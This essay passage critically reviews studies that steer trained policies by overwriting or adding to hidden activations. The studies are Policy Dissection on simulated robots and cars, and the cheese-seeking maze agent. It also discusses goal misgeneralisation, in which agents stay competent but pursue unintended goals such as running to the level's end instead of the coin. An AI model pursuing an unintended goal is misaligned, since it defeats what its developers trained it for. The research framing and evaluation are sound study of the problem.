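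The usual remedy is to rescale every recording to the same average and spread before the comparison. The paper doesn't mention doing this, although the software might. Li and colleagues rescale the finished discrepancies for one of their graphs, but only after choosing the units, so this cannot correct the choice.

### How far the sign can be trusted

The model of movement and the formula for *ρ* are hard to reconcile. According to the model, a unit sets the rate at which an attribute changes. If that rate follows a wave, the attribute follows the same wave a quarter of a cycle later, because it peaks when its rate of change falls to zero. The phase difference between the unit and the attribute is then *π*/2, so *ρ* is 0. This makes *v* = 0 for every *c*, so a unit that fits the model perfectly would be switched off.

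The problem disappears if the recordings contain the attribute's rate of change, because a unit that sets the rate moves in step with it. The paper is ambiguous about whether they do. Li and colleagues write in one place that they record the kinematic attributes, and in another that they transform the "change of kinematic attributes". Their list of attributes also includes both yaw and yaw rate, which is already the rate of change of yaw.

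Feedback can even make the formula predict the wrong sign. In the toy steering loop, the unit carries *z* = −*x*, where *x* is the heading error, and a positive *z* makes *x* grow. Suppose a gusty wind keeps swinging the robot from side to side. The unit always moves opposite to the heading error, so *p* is *π* and *ρ* is −1. According to the formula, a positive output should reduce *x*, but overwriting the unit with 1 makes *x* grow without end. Recording the turning rate instead of the heading error doesn't solve this, because in a regular swing the unit is about a quarter of a cycle out of phase with the turning rate, so *ρ* is near 0. Any unit that corrects an error tends to move opposite to it, and correcting errors is much of what a walking or driving policy does.

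The choice of frequency raises a further difficulty. Li and colleagues write that they measure the phase at the "predominant frequency", which should mean the frequency that is strongest in the signals. The printed equation, however, selects the frequency at which the two spectrograms differ most:

*ω*\* = argmax*_ω* Σ*_d* |SG(*d*, *ω* | *m*) − SG(*d*, *ω* | *s*)|

where *m* is the chosen unit. Suppose that the unit and the attribute both have a power of 10 at two cycles per second. At four cycles per second, the unit has a power of 1 and the attribute a power of 0.1. The predominant frequency is clearly two cycles per second, but the difference there is zero, so the equation selects four. The attribute hardly varies at that frequency, and its measured phase will be mostly noise. A closer match between the unit and the attribute makes this worse, because it reduces the difference at the frequencies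 they share. The equation may simply be a misprint. Adding the two spectrograms instead of subtracting them would select a frequency that is strong overall, which is closer to the description in the text.

Averaging the phase differences can also mislead, because angles wrap around. Phase differences of 170 and −170 degrees both mean that the unit and the attribute move in nearly opposite directions, but the ordinary average of the two angles is 0, which gives a *ρ* of 1 instead of a value near −1. If the phase difference varies at random from window to window, the positive and negative values also tend to cancel and bring *ρ* close to 1, so a unit with no consistent relationship to the attribute could get the same score as one that moves in perfect step with it. Averaging the phase differences as arrows on a circle would avoid this, since arrows pointing in random directions average to a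 very short arrow.

In practice these errors may do little harm. Someone who tunes *c* while watching the robot will notice if it speeds up when it should slow down, and can reverse the sign. Even if *ρ* is 0, they can ignore it and try a few positive and negative values directly. The behaviours can therefore be evoked even if the formula for *ρ* is wrong, so evoking them is only weak evidence that the formula is right.

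### Do the units specialise during training?

Li and colleagues also used the discrepancy to study how a policy learns. They trained a driving policy in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They then dissected the trained policy and found one unit matched to speed and another to side distance, the car's distance from the edge of the road. They plotted how well each unit matched its attribute at each stage of training.

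The discrepancy of the speed unit fell during training. It fell fastest between epochs 20 and 30 (an epoch is one round of training), when the share of episodes in which the car reached its destination rose rapidly. The discrepancy of the side-distance unit also fell, and it was strongly correlated with how often the car left the road. Li and colleagues concluded that units specialised for speed and side distance emerge during training and are crucial to the policy's success.

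The graphs fit that conclusion, but they show only a correlation. Almost everything about a policy changes as it learns to drive, so many measurements would correlate with its success rate. Better driving could itself lower the discrepancy. If the car speeds up and slows down less erratically, its speed signal loses power and so differs less from the activity of a quiet unit, even if the unit has not changed.

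The way Li and colleagues chose the units would also tend to produce a falling curve. They picked each unit because it had the lowest discrepancy at the end of training, then looked back at its history. If the discrepancies of 512 units drifted up and down at random, the unit that was lowest at the end would usually have been higher earlier on. Ruling this out would require showing that the chosen units fell further than such a selection would produce by chance, or choosing the units in one training run and looking for the same pattern in others.

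The graphs also hide the size of the change. Li and colleagues rescale each series of discrepancies so that its highest value becomes 1 and its lowest becomes 0:

*d̃* = (*d* − min *d*) / (max *d* − min *d*)

A fall from 510 to 500 and a fall from 500 to 5 both appear as a drop from 1 to 0. However, one detail supports their interpretation. The discrepancy formula sums over the windows in an episode without averaging, so longer episodes produce larger totals. A car that stays on the road usually drives for longer than one that leaves it early, so the discrepancy would tend to rise as the policy improves, but it fell.

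Intervening on the unit at different stages of training would be more informative. Researchers could save copies of the policy at several epochs and overwrite the speed unit in each copy with the same value. If this had little effect before epoch 20 but reliably slowed the car after epoch 30, that would be direct evidence that the unit gained control over speed in between. They could also test whether the policy's success depended on the unit by holding it at its average value in each copy and checking whether the car still reached its destination.

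## What Policy Dissection made robots and cars do

Li and colleagues manipulated the matched units in a simulated car and six simulated walking robots. The most striking results, such as Cassie's backflip, were shown only on video. The researchers also ran three scored tests, in which a car drove through heavy traffic, a four-legged robot walked among trees, and another four-legged robot followed a target heading. These tests measured braking, changing lanes and turning, but not flips, jumps or crouches.

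### Recipes for the demonstrations

The recipe for each demonstration lists the kinematic attributes whose units a person drives together. The Walker and the BipedalWalker in the table are two-legged figures that move only in a vertical plane, and the A1 is a small four-legged robot.

| Agent | Evoked behaviour | Attributes whose units the person drives |
|---|---|---|
| Cassie | Crouch, tiptoe | Body height |
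| Cassie | Jump | Knee force, forward speed |
| Cassie | Backflip | Body height, pitch, knee force |
| Cassie | Change of direction | Sideways movement or heading |
| Ant | Spin | Yaw rate |
| Ant | Stop | Forward speed |
| Ant | Sideways movement | Sideways speed, heading |
| Walker | Slowing down | Forward speed |
| Walker | One-legged hop | Torque in one knee |
| BipedalWalker | Jump | Upward speed |
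| BipedalWalker | Front flip | Upward speed, pitch |
| BipedalWalker | Recovery from a split | All the motor torques |
| A1 | Turn | Yaw or yaw rate |
| A1 | Stop | Forward speed, pitch |

Cassie can crouch or tiptoe using only the units matched to body height, but jumping requires units for knee force and forward speed together. Li and colleagues set the duration in advance, so each key press produces one jump.

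Cassie would have kept flipping if the researchers had not released the backflip units by hand, which suggests that it landed well enough to push off again. The push-off supplies the flip's total angular momentum, which the robot cannot change once both feet have left the ground, although it can spin faster by tucking in its legs. A hard push while the body pitches backwards may therefore be enough to turn the robot over, even if it does not control its movements in the air.

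Landing takes more control, which Cassie may have learned in ordinary training. Rudin and colleagues pushed their simulated robots every ten seconds to teach them a more stable stance. If Li and colleagues kept that setting, Cassie's policy was trained with the same pushes.

Setting a torque-related unit to a negative value disables the knee of one of the Walker's legs, and the Walker hops along on the other. This resembles the ablations by Meyes and colleagues, except that the agent keeps moving forward. The policy can hop without a stored hopping skill. It may be enough that the working leg keeps pushing and feedback from the body keeps the Walker upright.

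The BipedalWalker's front flip combines a unit for upward speed with one for pitch. Li and colleagues raised the torque limit on the agent's motors before training so that it could jump higher, so the flip depends on stronger motors as well as on the units. It is also easier than Cassie's backflip in one respect, because the BipedalWalker moves in only two dimensions and cannot fall sideways.

The BipedalWalker often fails by sliding into a split and cannot get up by itself. When a person drives the units matched to all its motor torques, it stands up and walks on. Driving a unit for every motor is close to controlling the motors directly, so this recovery is weak evidence that the policy had learned how to stand up.

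A sudden loss of speed can tip the A1 robot forward, so the recipe for stopping it adds a pitch unit to counteract this. The matching procedure had only found a unit for speed and a unit for pitch, so the person who wrote the recipe had to foresee the tipping or see it happen.

### What the researchers selected

Li and colleagues don't report how often any of these demonstrations worked. They don't say how many attempts Cassie's backflip took, how often the robot fell on landing, or whether the flip worked from every point in its stride. On their project page, they also show a person combining Cassie's skills to get through a parkour course. This is good evidence that the behaviours can follow one another, but it doesn't show how often such runs succeed.

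For the Ant, the Walker and the BipedalWalker, only the highest-scoring of five agents was dissected. This selection is fairly mild, because each agent was chosen for its score rather than for its flips. Even so, a high-scoring agent may have better balance than the other four, which could make it easier to manipulate.

The choice of recipes could matter more. Choosing three of ten attributes and giving each a positive or negative value allows 960 recipes (120 × 8), before anyone tunes the strengths. If someone tried hundreds of these and kept the most spectacular, a backflip would be weak evidence that the units had the roles assigned to them.

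Li and colleagues took a more principled approach and started from a description of the backflip. A recipe derived from a description of the movement is better evidence than one found by chance. But they don't list the recipes that failed, so we can't tell how often such a description was enough to produce a working recipe.

### What Cassie's training rewarded

Li and colleagues write that Cassie was "only trained to move forward", but the settings they report using, from Rudin and colleagues' legged_gym code, covered considerably more.

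Rudin and colleagues give each robot a random heading and velocity command and reward it for following the command in both horizontal directions, so a robot commanded to move sideways earns reward for walking sideways. *Case Study*, a set of notes on the legged_gym code, confirms that the program draws new commands during training and rewards the robot for matching a commanded turning rate.

If Cassie was trained with these commands, training had already rewarded its policy for sidestepping and turning. "Only trained to move forward" might then describe the command Cassie received during the demonstration. Or Li and colleagues may have restricted Cassie's commands during training without saying so in the paper.

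Jumping and flipping are different, because both would incur penalties under the ANYmal reward. Consider a jump that keeps the robot in the air for *T* = 0.6 seconds. The take-off speed is *v*₀ = *gT*/2, or about 2.9 metres per second, and the body rises about 44 centimetres. Under the ANYmal weights, the penalty is four times the square of the vertical speed for every second, so the flight costs

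∫ 4(*v*₀ − *gt*)² d*t* = 4*v*₀²*T*/3 ≈ 6.9 points

with the integral running from 0 to *T*. A full turn in the same time requires an angular speed of about 10.5 radians per second, which costs another 0.05 × 10.5² × 0.6, or about 3.3 points. Following the commands perfectly for 0.6 seconds earns at most 0.9 points.

One reward term, the one for long steps, favours jumping. It adds points for each foot that stays off the ground for more than half a second, but only once, when the foot lands. For this jump, it adds less than 0.01 points in total.

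Cassie's reward weights may differ from ANYmal's. If its penalty on vertical speed were only an eighth as large, the jump would still lose about 0.9 points, as much as perfect tracking could earn in that time. If it had no penalty on rotation, a flip would lose points mainly for its vertical speed. Cassie also cannot earn its extra reward for standing on one foot while both feet are in the air. Training therefore probably discouraged the jump and the backflip, but how strongly is uncertain.

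Crouching and tiptoeing are much closer to normal walking. None of the nine terms in the published ANYmal reward sets a target for body height, although *Case Study* lists a penalty for departing from a target height among the terms available in the code. The vertical-speed penalty applies only while the body is moving up or down, so it does not discourage the robot from staying low.

Rudin and colleagues found that some of their policies walked with the body unreasonably high or low until they tuned the reward. They also trained Cassie on stairs, slopes and rough ground, where a robot has to bend and straighten its legs by different amounts. A crouch may therefore be an exaggerated version of something Cassie did regularly. The backflip is much further from what Cassie did in training, although both are listed together as discovered skills.

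The four senses of "absent from the reward" sort the demonstrations and tests as follows:

| Evoked behaviour | Relation to the training reward |
|---|---|
| Cassie's jump and backflip | Probably penalised |
| Cassie's crouch and tiptoe | Neither rewarded nor needed as fixed postures, although rough ground requires changes in height |
| Cassie's sidestep and turn | Rewarded under another command, if training used the published commands |
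| ANYmal's turn | Rewarded under another command |
| The Ant's spin, the Walker's hop and the BipedalWalker's jump and front flip | Neither rewarded nor needed |
| Stopping in the Ant, Walker and A1 | Neither rewarded nor needed, since these agents earn reward by moving forward |
| The A1's turn | Used as a part of rewarded behaviour, because staying on course over bumps requires small turns |
| The car's braking and lane changes | Used as a part of rewarded behaviour |

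The BipedalWalker's recovery from a split doesn't fit any of these senses. An agent that stands up can walk forward again and collect more reward, but training failed to produce this behaviour. Manipulating the units corrected this failure at the rewarded task.

### A car in harder traffic

The driving policies trained in 50 quiet scenes and first encountered obstacles in the 20 test scenes. The policies could detect these obstacles because their observations included simulated laser measurements of the distance to objects up to 50 metres away, in 240 directions.

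Li and colleagues compared several ways of sharing control between a person and a driving policy. Five licensed drivers took part. In one arrangement, a person who saw trouble coming took over the steering and throttle until it had passed. In another, the person pressed a key that overwrote a braking or lane-changing unit while the policy kept driving. The researchers tested policies trained with two algorithms, PPO and SAC. The figures are averages for each scene.

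| Driver | Success rate | Collision cost | Steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.95 | 0.47 | 405.57 |
| PPO policy alone | 0.75 | 3.37 | None |
| PPO policy, person takes the controls | 0.92 | 0.32 | 30.58 |
| PPO policy, person drives units | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.55 |
| SAC policy alone | 0.75 | 5.75 | None |
| SAC policy, person takes the controls | 0.90 | 0.42 | 26.52 |
| SAC policy, person drives units | 0.95 | 0.80 | 2.85 |

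The PPO policy alone drove the car to its destination in an average of 15 of the 20 scenes, and in 19 when a person could manipulate its internal units. The number of steps the car spent in collisions over 20 scenes fell from about 67 to 1.

The cost is the more informative of the two measures, because collisions with vehicles and obstacles do not end an episode. A car can hit several cones, reach its destination and still count as a success.

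This rule may also explain part of the policies' poor safety. The training reward penalises a crash only at the last step of an episode. If collisions didn't end episodes during training either, a policy could hit another car and drive on without a penalty, so training would have done less to discourage collisions.

#### How much the person contributed

Most of the improvement from manipulating the PPO policy's units also appears when a person simply steers the car at the right moments. Direct takeover raised the success rate from 0.75 to 0.92, while manipulating units raised it to 0.95, a difference of 0.6 scenes out of 20. The collision cost fell from 3.37 to 0.32 with direct takeover and to 0.05 with the units.

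Manipulating the SAC policy's units produced a collision cost of 0.80, higher than the 0.42 for direct takeover and the 0.47 for a person driving alone. The claim of "almost zero cost" in the paper's introduction is true of the PPO policy but not of the SAC policy.

The clearest advantage of manipulating the units is that a person needs to give fewer commands. A person gave input in about 2.5 steps per scene when manipulating the PPO policy's units and in about 31 when taking over the controls. After a key press, the policy continues to steer, follow the road and react to what its sensors detect.

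The paper's table calls these counts "human involvement", but they measure how often people acted and leave out much of the human effort. A unit can stay overwritten long after the key press, so a single counted step can affect many later ones. The person also has to watch the road throughout the scene to press the right key two or three times. People driving alone gave input in about 406 steps per scene, which suggests that scenes last for hundreds of steps.

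Practice could also have affected the results, because a person who has already driven a scene knows where the cones are. Li and colleagues don't say in what order people tried the arrangements, or whether they saw the same 20 scenes each time.

#### Other networks and other units

Li and colleagues repeated the test, with a person driving the units, on two other PPO networks. The one that used ReLU instead of tanh reached a success rate of 0.88 and a collision cost of 0.35. The one with six hidden layers of 128 units, instead of two layers of 256, reached a success rate of 0.90 and a collision cost of 0.48.

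The researchers concluded that the method is "invariant" to the network architecture and the training algorithm. The results show that people could use units from several kinds of network, but there are no scores for the ReLU and six-layer policies driving alone, so the size of the improvement is unknown for both.

The researchers also did not test random or lower-ranked units here, a comparison still needed to evaluate the matching procedure. They could have given people a second set of keys, linked to random units tuned with the same care, without telling them which set was which.

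Instead of changing hidden units, a simpler program could add a fixed amount to the policy's steering output for a second when a person presses a key, then let the policy recover. This would also take only a few key presses per scene. If it worked as well, the low number of commands would be a benefit of shared control in general rather than of changing hidden units.

### A robot that cannot detect trees

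In the second test, the A1 robot had to move as far as possible through simulated terrain with randomly scattered trees. Its policy had trained on bumpy ground without obstacles, with a reward for moving forward quickly. At each step the policy received four measurements of the body's orientation and turning, twelve joint angles and twelve joint torques for each of the last three steps, or 84 numbers in total. None of these measured the surroundings, so the policy could not detect a tree before touching it.

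Li and colleagues had a person use keys to control units related to turning and speed. They compared the result with a policy that received depth images from a camera and had trained directly among the obstacles. They reported distances without a unit of measurement, but these are presumably in metres.

| Controller | Distance moved | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without a camera, alone | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 18.23 ± 10.55 |
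| Policy without a camera, person drives units | 16.94 ± 3.08 | 413.93 ± 93.33 |
| Policy with a camera, trained among obstacles | 18.64 ± 6.45 | 445.47 ± 190.85 |

The camera policy went slightly further on average, but its results varied widely. With five runs each, the difference of 1.70 has a standard error of about 3.2, so the test cannot show which is better. It does support the weaker claim that a person and the policy without a camera can together perform similarly to a policy trained for the task.

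When the robot walked alone, it moved 6.55 in every run, give or take 0.04. Such a small spread suggests that it ran into the same tree or group of trees each time. If so, 6.55 measures where an obstacle stood in its path, and a different arrangement of trees could have made the improvement look larger or smaller.

Only the person could see the trees, so the person did all the obstacle avoidance. The policy moved the robot's twelve joints to keep it upright on uneven ground, which no one could easily do from a keyboard. The A1 test therefore shows what the trained policy contributes more clearly than the driving test does, because people could do the whole driving task themselves.

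Even so, only the direction and timing of the A1's turns were new. The robot already had to correct its heading to keep moving forward over bumps, and driving the yaw unit made it turn for longer or at a different moment. A person can therefore use this ability for a new purpose, but the test isn't evidence that the policy had learned anything about obstacles.

Some participants told Li and colleagues that the A1 was harder to work with than the car. They were used to driving but not to controlling a legged robot, and some didn't think about how a slope would affect its posture. The results may therefore depend on the operator's experience, but the paper gives only the average over five people.

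### Following a heading

The third test measured how precisely a unit can control the direction of an ANYmal robot. Li and colleagues used a policy trained to follow commanded turning rates. In the usual setup, an outside PID controller compared the robot's heading with the target and sent the policy a turning command. In the unit setup, they kept the command at 0 and had the controller drive the yaw unit instead.

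Graphs of the heading error showed similar precision in both arrangements, but the robot took slightly longer to respond to a new target when the controller acted through the unit.

This pattern could arise even if the unit controlled turning rather weakly. Suppose that the outside controller reduces the heading error *e* by a fixed share *g* at each step:

*e*_next = (1 − *g*)*e*

Suppose *g* is 0.5 when the controller uses the command input and 0.2 when it uses the unit. An initial error of 1 radian then falls to about 0.001 after 10 steps with the command input and after 31 steps with the unit. The robot takes about three times as long to turn with the unit but settles on the same heading. Final precision therefore mainly tests the outside controller, and response time is more informative about the unit.

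A turning command of 0 means the policy should keep its heading steady, and the policy observes how fast the body is turning. The rest of the network should therefore have worked against the turn, but the controller could overcome this resistance through a single unit. Few units may be able to do that, but the paper doesn't test any others.

However, the policy had been trained to turn on command, so it had already learned a pathway from the turning command to the legs, and the matched unit may be part of that pathway. A policy that never received turning commands might spread its control of yaw over many units, and this test cannot show whether manipulating one of them would control yaw as precisely.

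### Independent use of the driving code

Independent checks of Policy Dissection are hard to find. Students in the UCLA RL Course tested the released driving policy on three road maps, with and without a person controlling its units.

| Map | Collision cost, policy alone | Collision cost, person drives units | Reward, policy alone | Reward, person drives units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0 | 345.5 | 438.1 |
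| 2 | 8 | 0 | 297.9 | 341.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 431.9 | 439.8 |

The car reached its destination every time, even when it had a collision cost of 17, which shows why success rates alone are a poor measure of safe driving. The students describe the policy driving straight into barrels. At another obstacle, it slowed slightly and then got past by bumping into things.

The students' results agree with those of Li and colleagues, but they are a limited check. The students don't say how many drives each figure is based on, and they used the units and values that came with the code. Their results confirm that the original lane-changing and braking commands work when other people run them. Replicating the method would require training a new policy, running the frequency match and testing whether the units it selected could control the car.

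Other researchers have since used PID controllers to set activations in a different kind of network, one that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions (*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). They found that a PID controller could improve the steering of a behaviour but leave the robot less able to complete its task, because the controller reacts only to past errors. They therefore trained a second policy for each task, which started from the PID controller's signal and was rewarded for both the desired behaviour and completing the task.

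The same trade-off could affect the ANYmal test. Li and colleagues describe the robot's turning as smooth and stable, but they measured only its heading error. The robot could have followed its heading accurately while walking more slowly than commanded or using more energy, and the published graphs would not show this.

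## A maze agent redirected by one activation

Li and colleagues changed how a body moved, while a person or an outside controller decided where it should go. Mini and colleagues instead changed the destination of their cheese-seeking maze agent, whose network still controlled its movements. When they overwrote one activation, the agent often went to a part of the maze with no cheese.

### An agent that learned the wrong destination

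In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the maze network to study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. In another of their games, a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. If the agent had got stuck or run into an enemy, that would have shown a loss of capability instead.

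Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path *τ* that an agent takes in the new situation. Under one, the agent is trying to maximise some reward *R*, though we don't know which. Under the other, it is a "device" that follows some fixed rule. The first explanation gives the path a probability of

*p*_agent(*τ*) = Σ*_R* *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*)

where *η*(*R*) is how plausible each reward was beforehand. A similar sum over devices gives *p*_device(*τ*). A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and *p*_agent is larger than *p*_device on average. This definition refers only to behaviour, so an agent can satisfy it whether or not anything inside its network represents a goal.

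Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks. For network *n*, they placed the cheese at random within the top-right *n* × *n* squares of each maze. Mini and colleagues mainly studied network 5, which had trained on 100,000 mazes and received a reward of 10 whenever it reached the cheese. Its input is a 64-by-64-pixel image of the whole maze, and it can move in one of four directions or stay put.

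After training, Mini and colleagues tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, provided that the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separated at some point, which they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In many of the others it went towards the corner, and in some it reached neither.

The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was near the corner, few steps from the decision square, or close to that square in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because it doesn't affect how long the agent takes to walk around the walls. A statistical model using all three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The distances therefore improve the prediction but leave much of the behaviour unexplained.

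### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

To find out how the network represents the cheese, Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and looked at pictures of the activations in one layer's 128 channels. In 11 channels, the positive activations visibly moved with the cheese. This search is even simpler than the frequency matching of Li and colleagues, and like that method, it can only suggest candidates.

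Mini and colleagues tested the 11 candidate channels by replacing their activations with those from a second maze with different walls, leaving the other 117 channels alone. If the 11 channels affect the agent's behaviour only by representing where the cheese is, this should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is elsewhere in the second maze, the agent should act as if the cheese had moved there.

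Across 200 mazes, copying from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases. Copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. The position of the cheese therefore accounts for much of the channels' influence, but the channels must also carry some other information, because the second figure is well above zero.

The 40% may look low because a new cheese position doesn't always call for a new action. Both positions can lie along the same branch of the maze, and the agent sometimes ignores real cheese. In further examples, Mini and colleagues copied activations from mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, and the agent usually went to the top-right corner instead.

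They also compared the 11 channels with 11 randomly chosen others, this time measuring the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, moving the cheese increased the effect of the cheese-tracking channels but not of the random ones. However, the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect than the random ones even when the cheese had not moved. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. They suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the agent's actions in general.

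### Setting one activation to 5.5

In one experiment, Mini and colleagues used only channel 55, one of the 11. They chose a target square in the maze, found the matching position in the channel's 16-by-16 grid and set the activation there to +5.5, leaving the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The match is approximate because the full maze is 25 squares wide, so each grid position covers about one and a half squares in each direction.

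The researchers tried a range of strengths on a single maze, chose +5.5 by hand and then used it on other mazes. Real cheese produces values of around 0.6 in this channel, so the edit is about nine times as strong. The agent often walked to the target region instead of the real cheese.

Overwriting made the toy robot turn in circles, but the maze agent could still find its way. Channel 55 mainly carries the position of the cheese, which stays fixed while the agent walks. The network still receives a new image after every step and can still locate the agent and the walls.

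#### Measuring how well the edit worked

Mini and colleagues measured the effect with a quantity called the normalised path probability. Their mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path from the start to any square. If the policy gives the correct actions along this path the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ*, the normalised path probability is their geometric mean:

*P* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*)

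Without the root, this would be the probability that the agent walks to the target without a wrong move. That probability shrinks as the path gets longer, even if the agent is equally reliable at every step. Taking the root removes the effect of length, but it can hide a failure.

| Path | Probability of walking straight there | Normalised path probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
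| 20 steps at 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 9 steps at 0.95 and one at 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the agent follows the right corridor but almost always takes the wrong turn at one junction. It walks straight to the target in fewer than 1% of attempts, yet it scores 0.60.

With the cheese removed, Mini and colleagues targeted every open square in turn. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average normalised path probability was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, using a weaker value of +1.0 in each. These figures are per-step probabilities, not success rates. On a single 20-step path, the increase would make a direct walk to the target about four times as likely, but its probability would still be below one in a thousand. The averages also combine squares that the agent reaches easily with squares that it almost never reaches.

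Even without an edit, the network tends to walk towards the top-right corner, so it scores well on squares along the way. Mini and colleagues show these unedited scores as a heat map but don't give an average to compare with 0.647. For an edit of several cheese channels, they plot the ratio of the edited score to the unedited one. On average, the ratio stays above 1 at every distance from the route to the corner, so the edit helped even for targets far from that route.

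The edit often failed to redirect the agent to the target. The score fell from about 0.9 for targets on the route to the top-right corner to below 0.3 for targets 25 steps from that route. An agent choosing at random between its five actions would score 0.2. When the edit failed, the agent typically went to that corner, and in some mazes its most likely path did not change.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of tracking cheese besides the 11 channels. This is plausible, but the edit also imitates cheese poorly, because it uses one very large value instead of the pattern that real cheese produces. Copying all 11 channels from a maze with cheese on the target square, and scoring the result the same way, would help distinguish the two explanations.

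### Adding and subtracting differences

Mini and colleagues also changed the agent's destination by activation addition. They computed a "cheese vector" from two images of the same maze with the agent at its starting square, one with the cheese and one without. If *h* stands for all 32,768 activations in the layer, the vector is

*v* = *h*(cheese, start) − *h*(no cheese, start)

They then replaced *h* with *h* + *αv* at every step. With *α* = −1, the result at the starting square is, by simple algebra, exactly *h*(no cheese, start), so the network behaves there as if the cheese were gone. The agent's behaviour after it moves is more interesting, because the activations change and the vector no longer matches them exactly.

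Subtracting the cheese vector still worked, lowering the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. A random vector with entries of similar size made the agent's choices incoherent, so disturbance alone did not explain the effect. Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent more likely to seek the cheese.

The researchers made a "top-right vector" by altering a maze so that the agent could get closer to the extreme top-right corner, then subtracting the agent's activations in the original maze from those in the altered one. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, though Mini and colleagues show this effect only in a graph. Subtracting the vector did not make the agent less likely to head there.

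| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | No change in cheese-seeking | Agent mostly ignores the cheese |
| Top-right | Agent heads for the corner more often | No reduction in corner-seeking |

Mini and colleagues suggest that the cheese vector represents the presence of cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would then remove that information, while adding it would only repeat information the network already has. If the vector instead represented a desire for cheese, adding it should have strengthened that desire. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze, which supports their explanation. But the explanation is incomplete, because in some mazes the agent behaved differently after the subtraction than it did when there was no cheese.

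The top-right vector is harder to explain. Turner, who supervised the maze project, reports that in one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding all of it drew the agent strongly to the corner. At 20 times the normal strength, the agent's choices broke down and it tended to move down or left wherever it was. A vector from one maze often worked in others, but one from a very small maze sent the agent to the centre of a larger one.

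When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Poupart and colleagues later found that this method of building a vector from two contrasting situations failed in a small grid world.

### What was new about the destination

Training never rewarded the agent for walking to a square in the middle or at the bottom of a large maze, but it did reward the agent for finding its way to cheese in mazes with many different layouts. The redirected agent therefore uses its trained ability to navigate to reach a destination that training didn't reward, much as the A1 robot turned around trees using its ability to correct its course. The redirected walk departs much less from training than Cassie's backflip does.

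Even the destination is not always new to the agent. The training mazes ranged from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and the top-right 5-by-5 area covers all of any maze that is 5 by 5 or smaller. The agent had therefore probably found cheese in every part of the smallest mazes, which may have helped it learn to follow the cheese as well as head for the corner.

The experimenters supplied only eight bits of information in each maze, by choosing one of 256 grid positions, and they used the same strength every time. The network turned this choice into a sequence of moves around the walls, which may be dozens of steps long in a large maze. Bush and colleagues intervened in more detail in their Sokoban agent, altering the route itself.

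Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing a goal. The evidence is at least as consistent with the idea that the channels represent only the cheese's location and later layers determine whether the agent goes there. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, which suggests that later layers process the two signals in the same way. On this reading, the +5.5 edit makes the agent detect cheese where there is none but does not change its goals.

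Mazes in which the agent ignores the cheese and walks to the corner could help decide between the two descriptions. In these mazes, the channels' positive activations should appear at the corner if the channels represent the agent's current destination, and at the cheese if they represent the cheese.

### Other networks and other mazes

Most of these results come from one network. Turner repeated the cheese-vector experiment on the other 14 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, and judged the results by looking at maps of the agent's choices. The method worked on every network that ever went out of its way for cheese, although the result for network 2 was somewhat ambiguous. Network 1 had only ever found cheese in the corner square and ignored it elsewhere, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove. These checks tested the cheese vector, so they don't show whether a single activation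 could redirect the other networks.

The 15 networks differed in where the cheese lay during training. Later work on similar agents shows that networks can differ even when their training is the same. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) followed up another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to have learned to seek a colour rather than a shape.

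Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in simpler mazes. In one test, 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds chose between a yellow gem and a green line. Many chose the line and others chose the gem, and nearly all navigated well. The researchers traced much of this difference to how computers store images. Yellow is stored as a red part and a green part, and each agent had learned to detect the yellow line mainly through one part or through both. An agent that relies on the green part can still detect a green line, but one that relies on the red part may not.

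The 11 channels are called "cheese-tracking" because of what they do in mazes where cheese is the only object, so the network might similarly detect the cheese by its colour alone. A network retrained with a new seed might detect it in another way and use different channels. Repeating the visual search and the +5.5 edit on several retrained networks would show how much of the result applies to other networks.

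Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities across 108 maze agents, each trained to reach either one object or two in sequence. They tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they gave every object a score, much like a chess rating, based on the agent's choices. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never rewarded them for choosing between such pairs.

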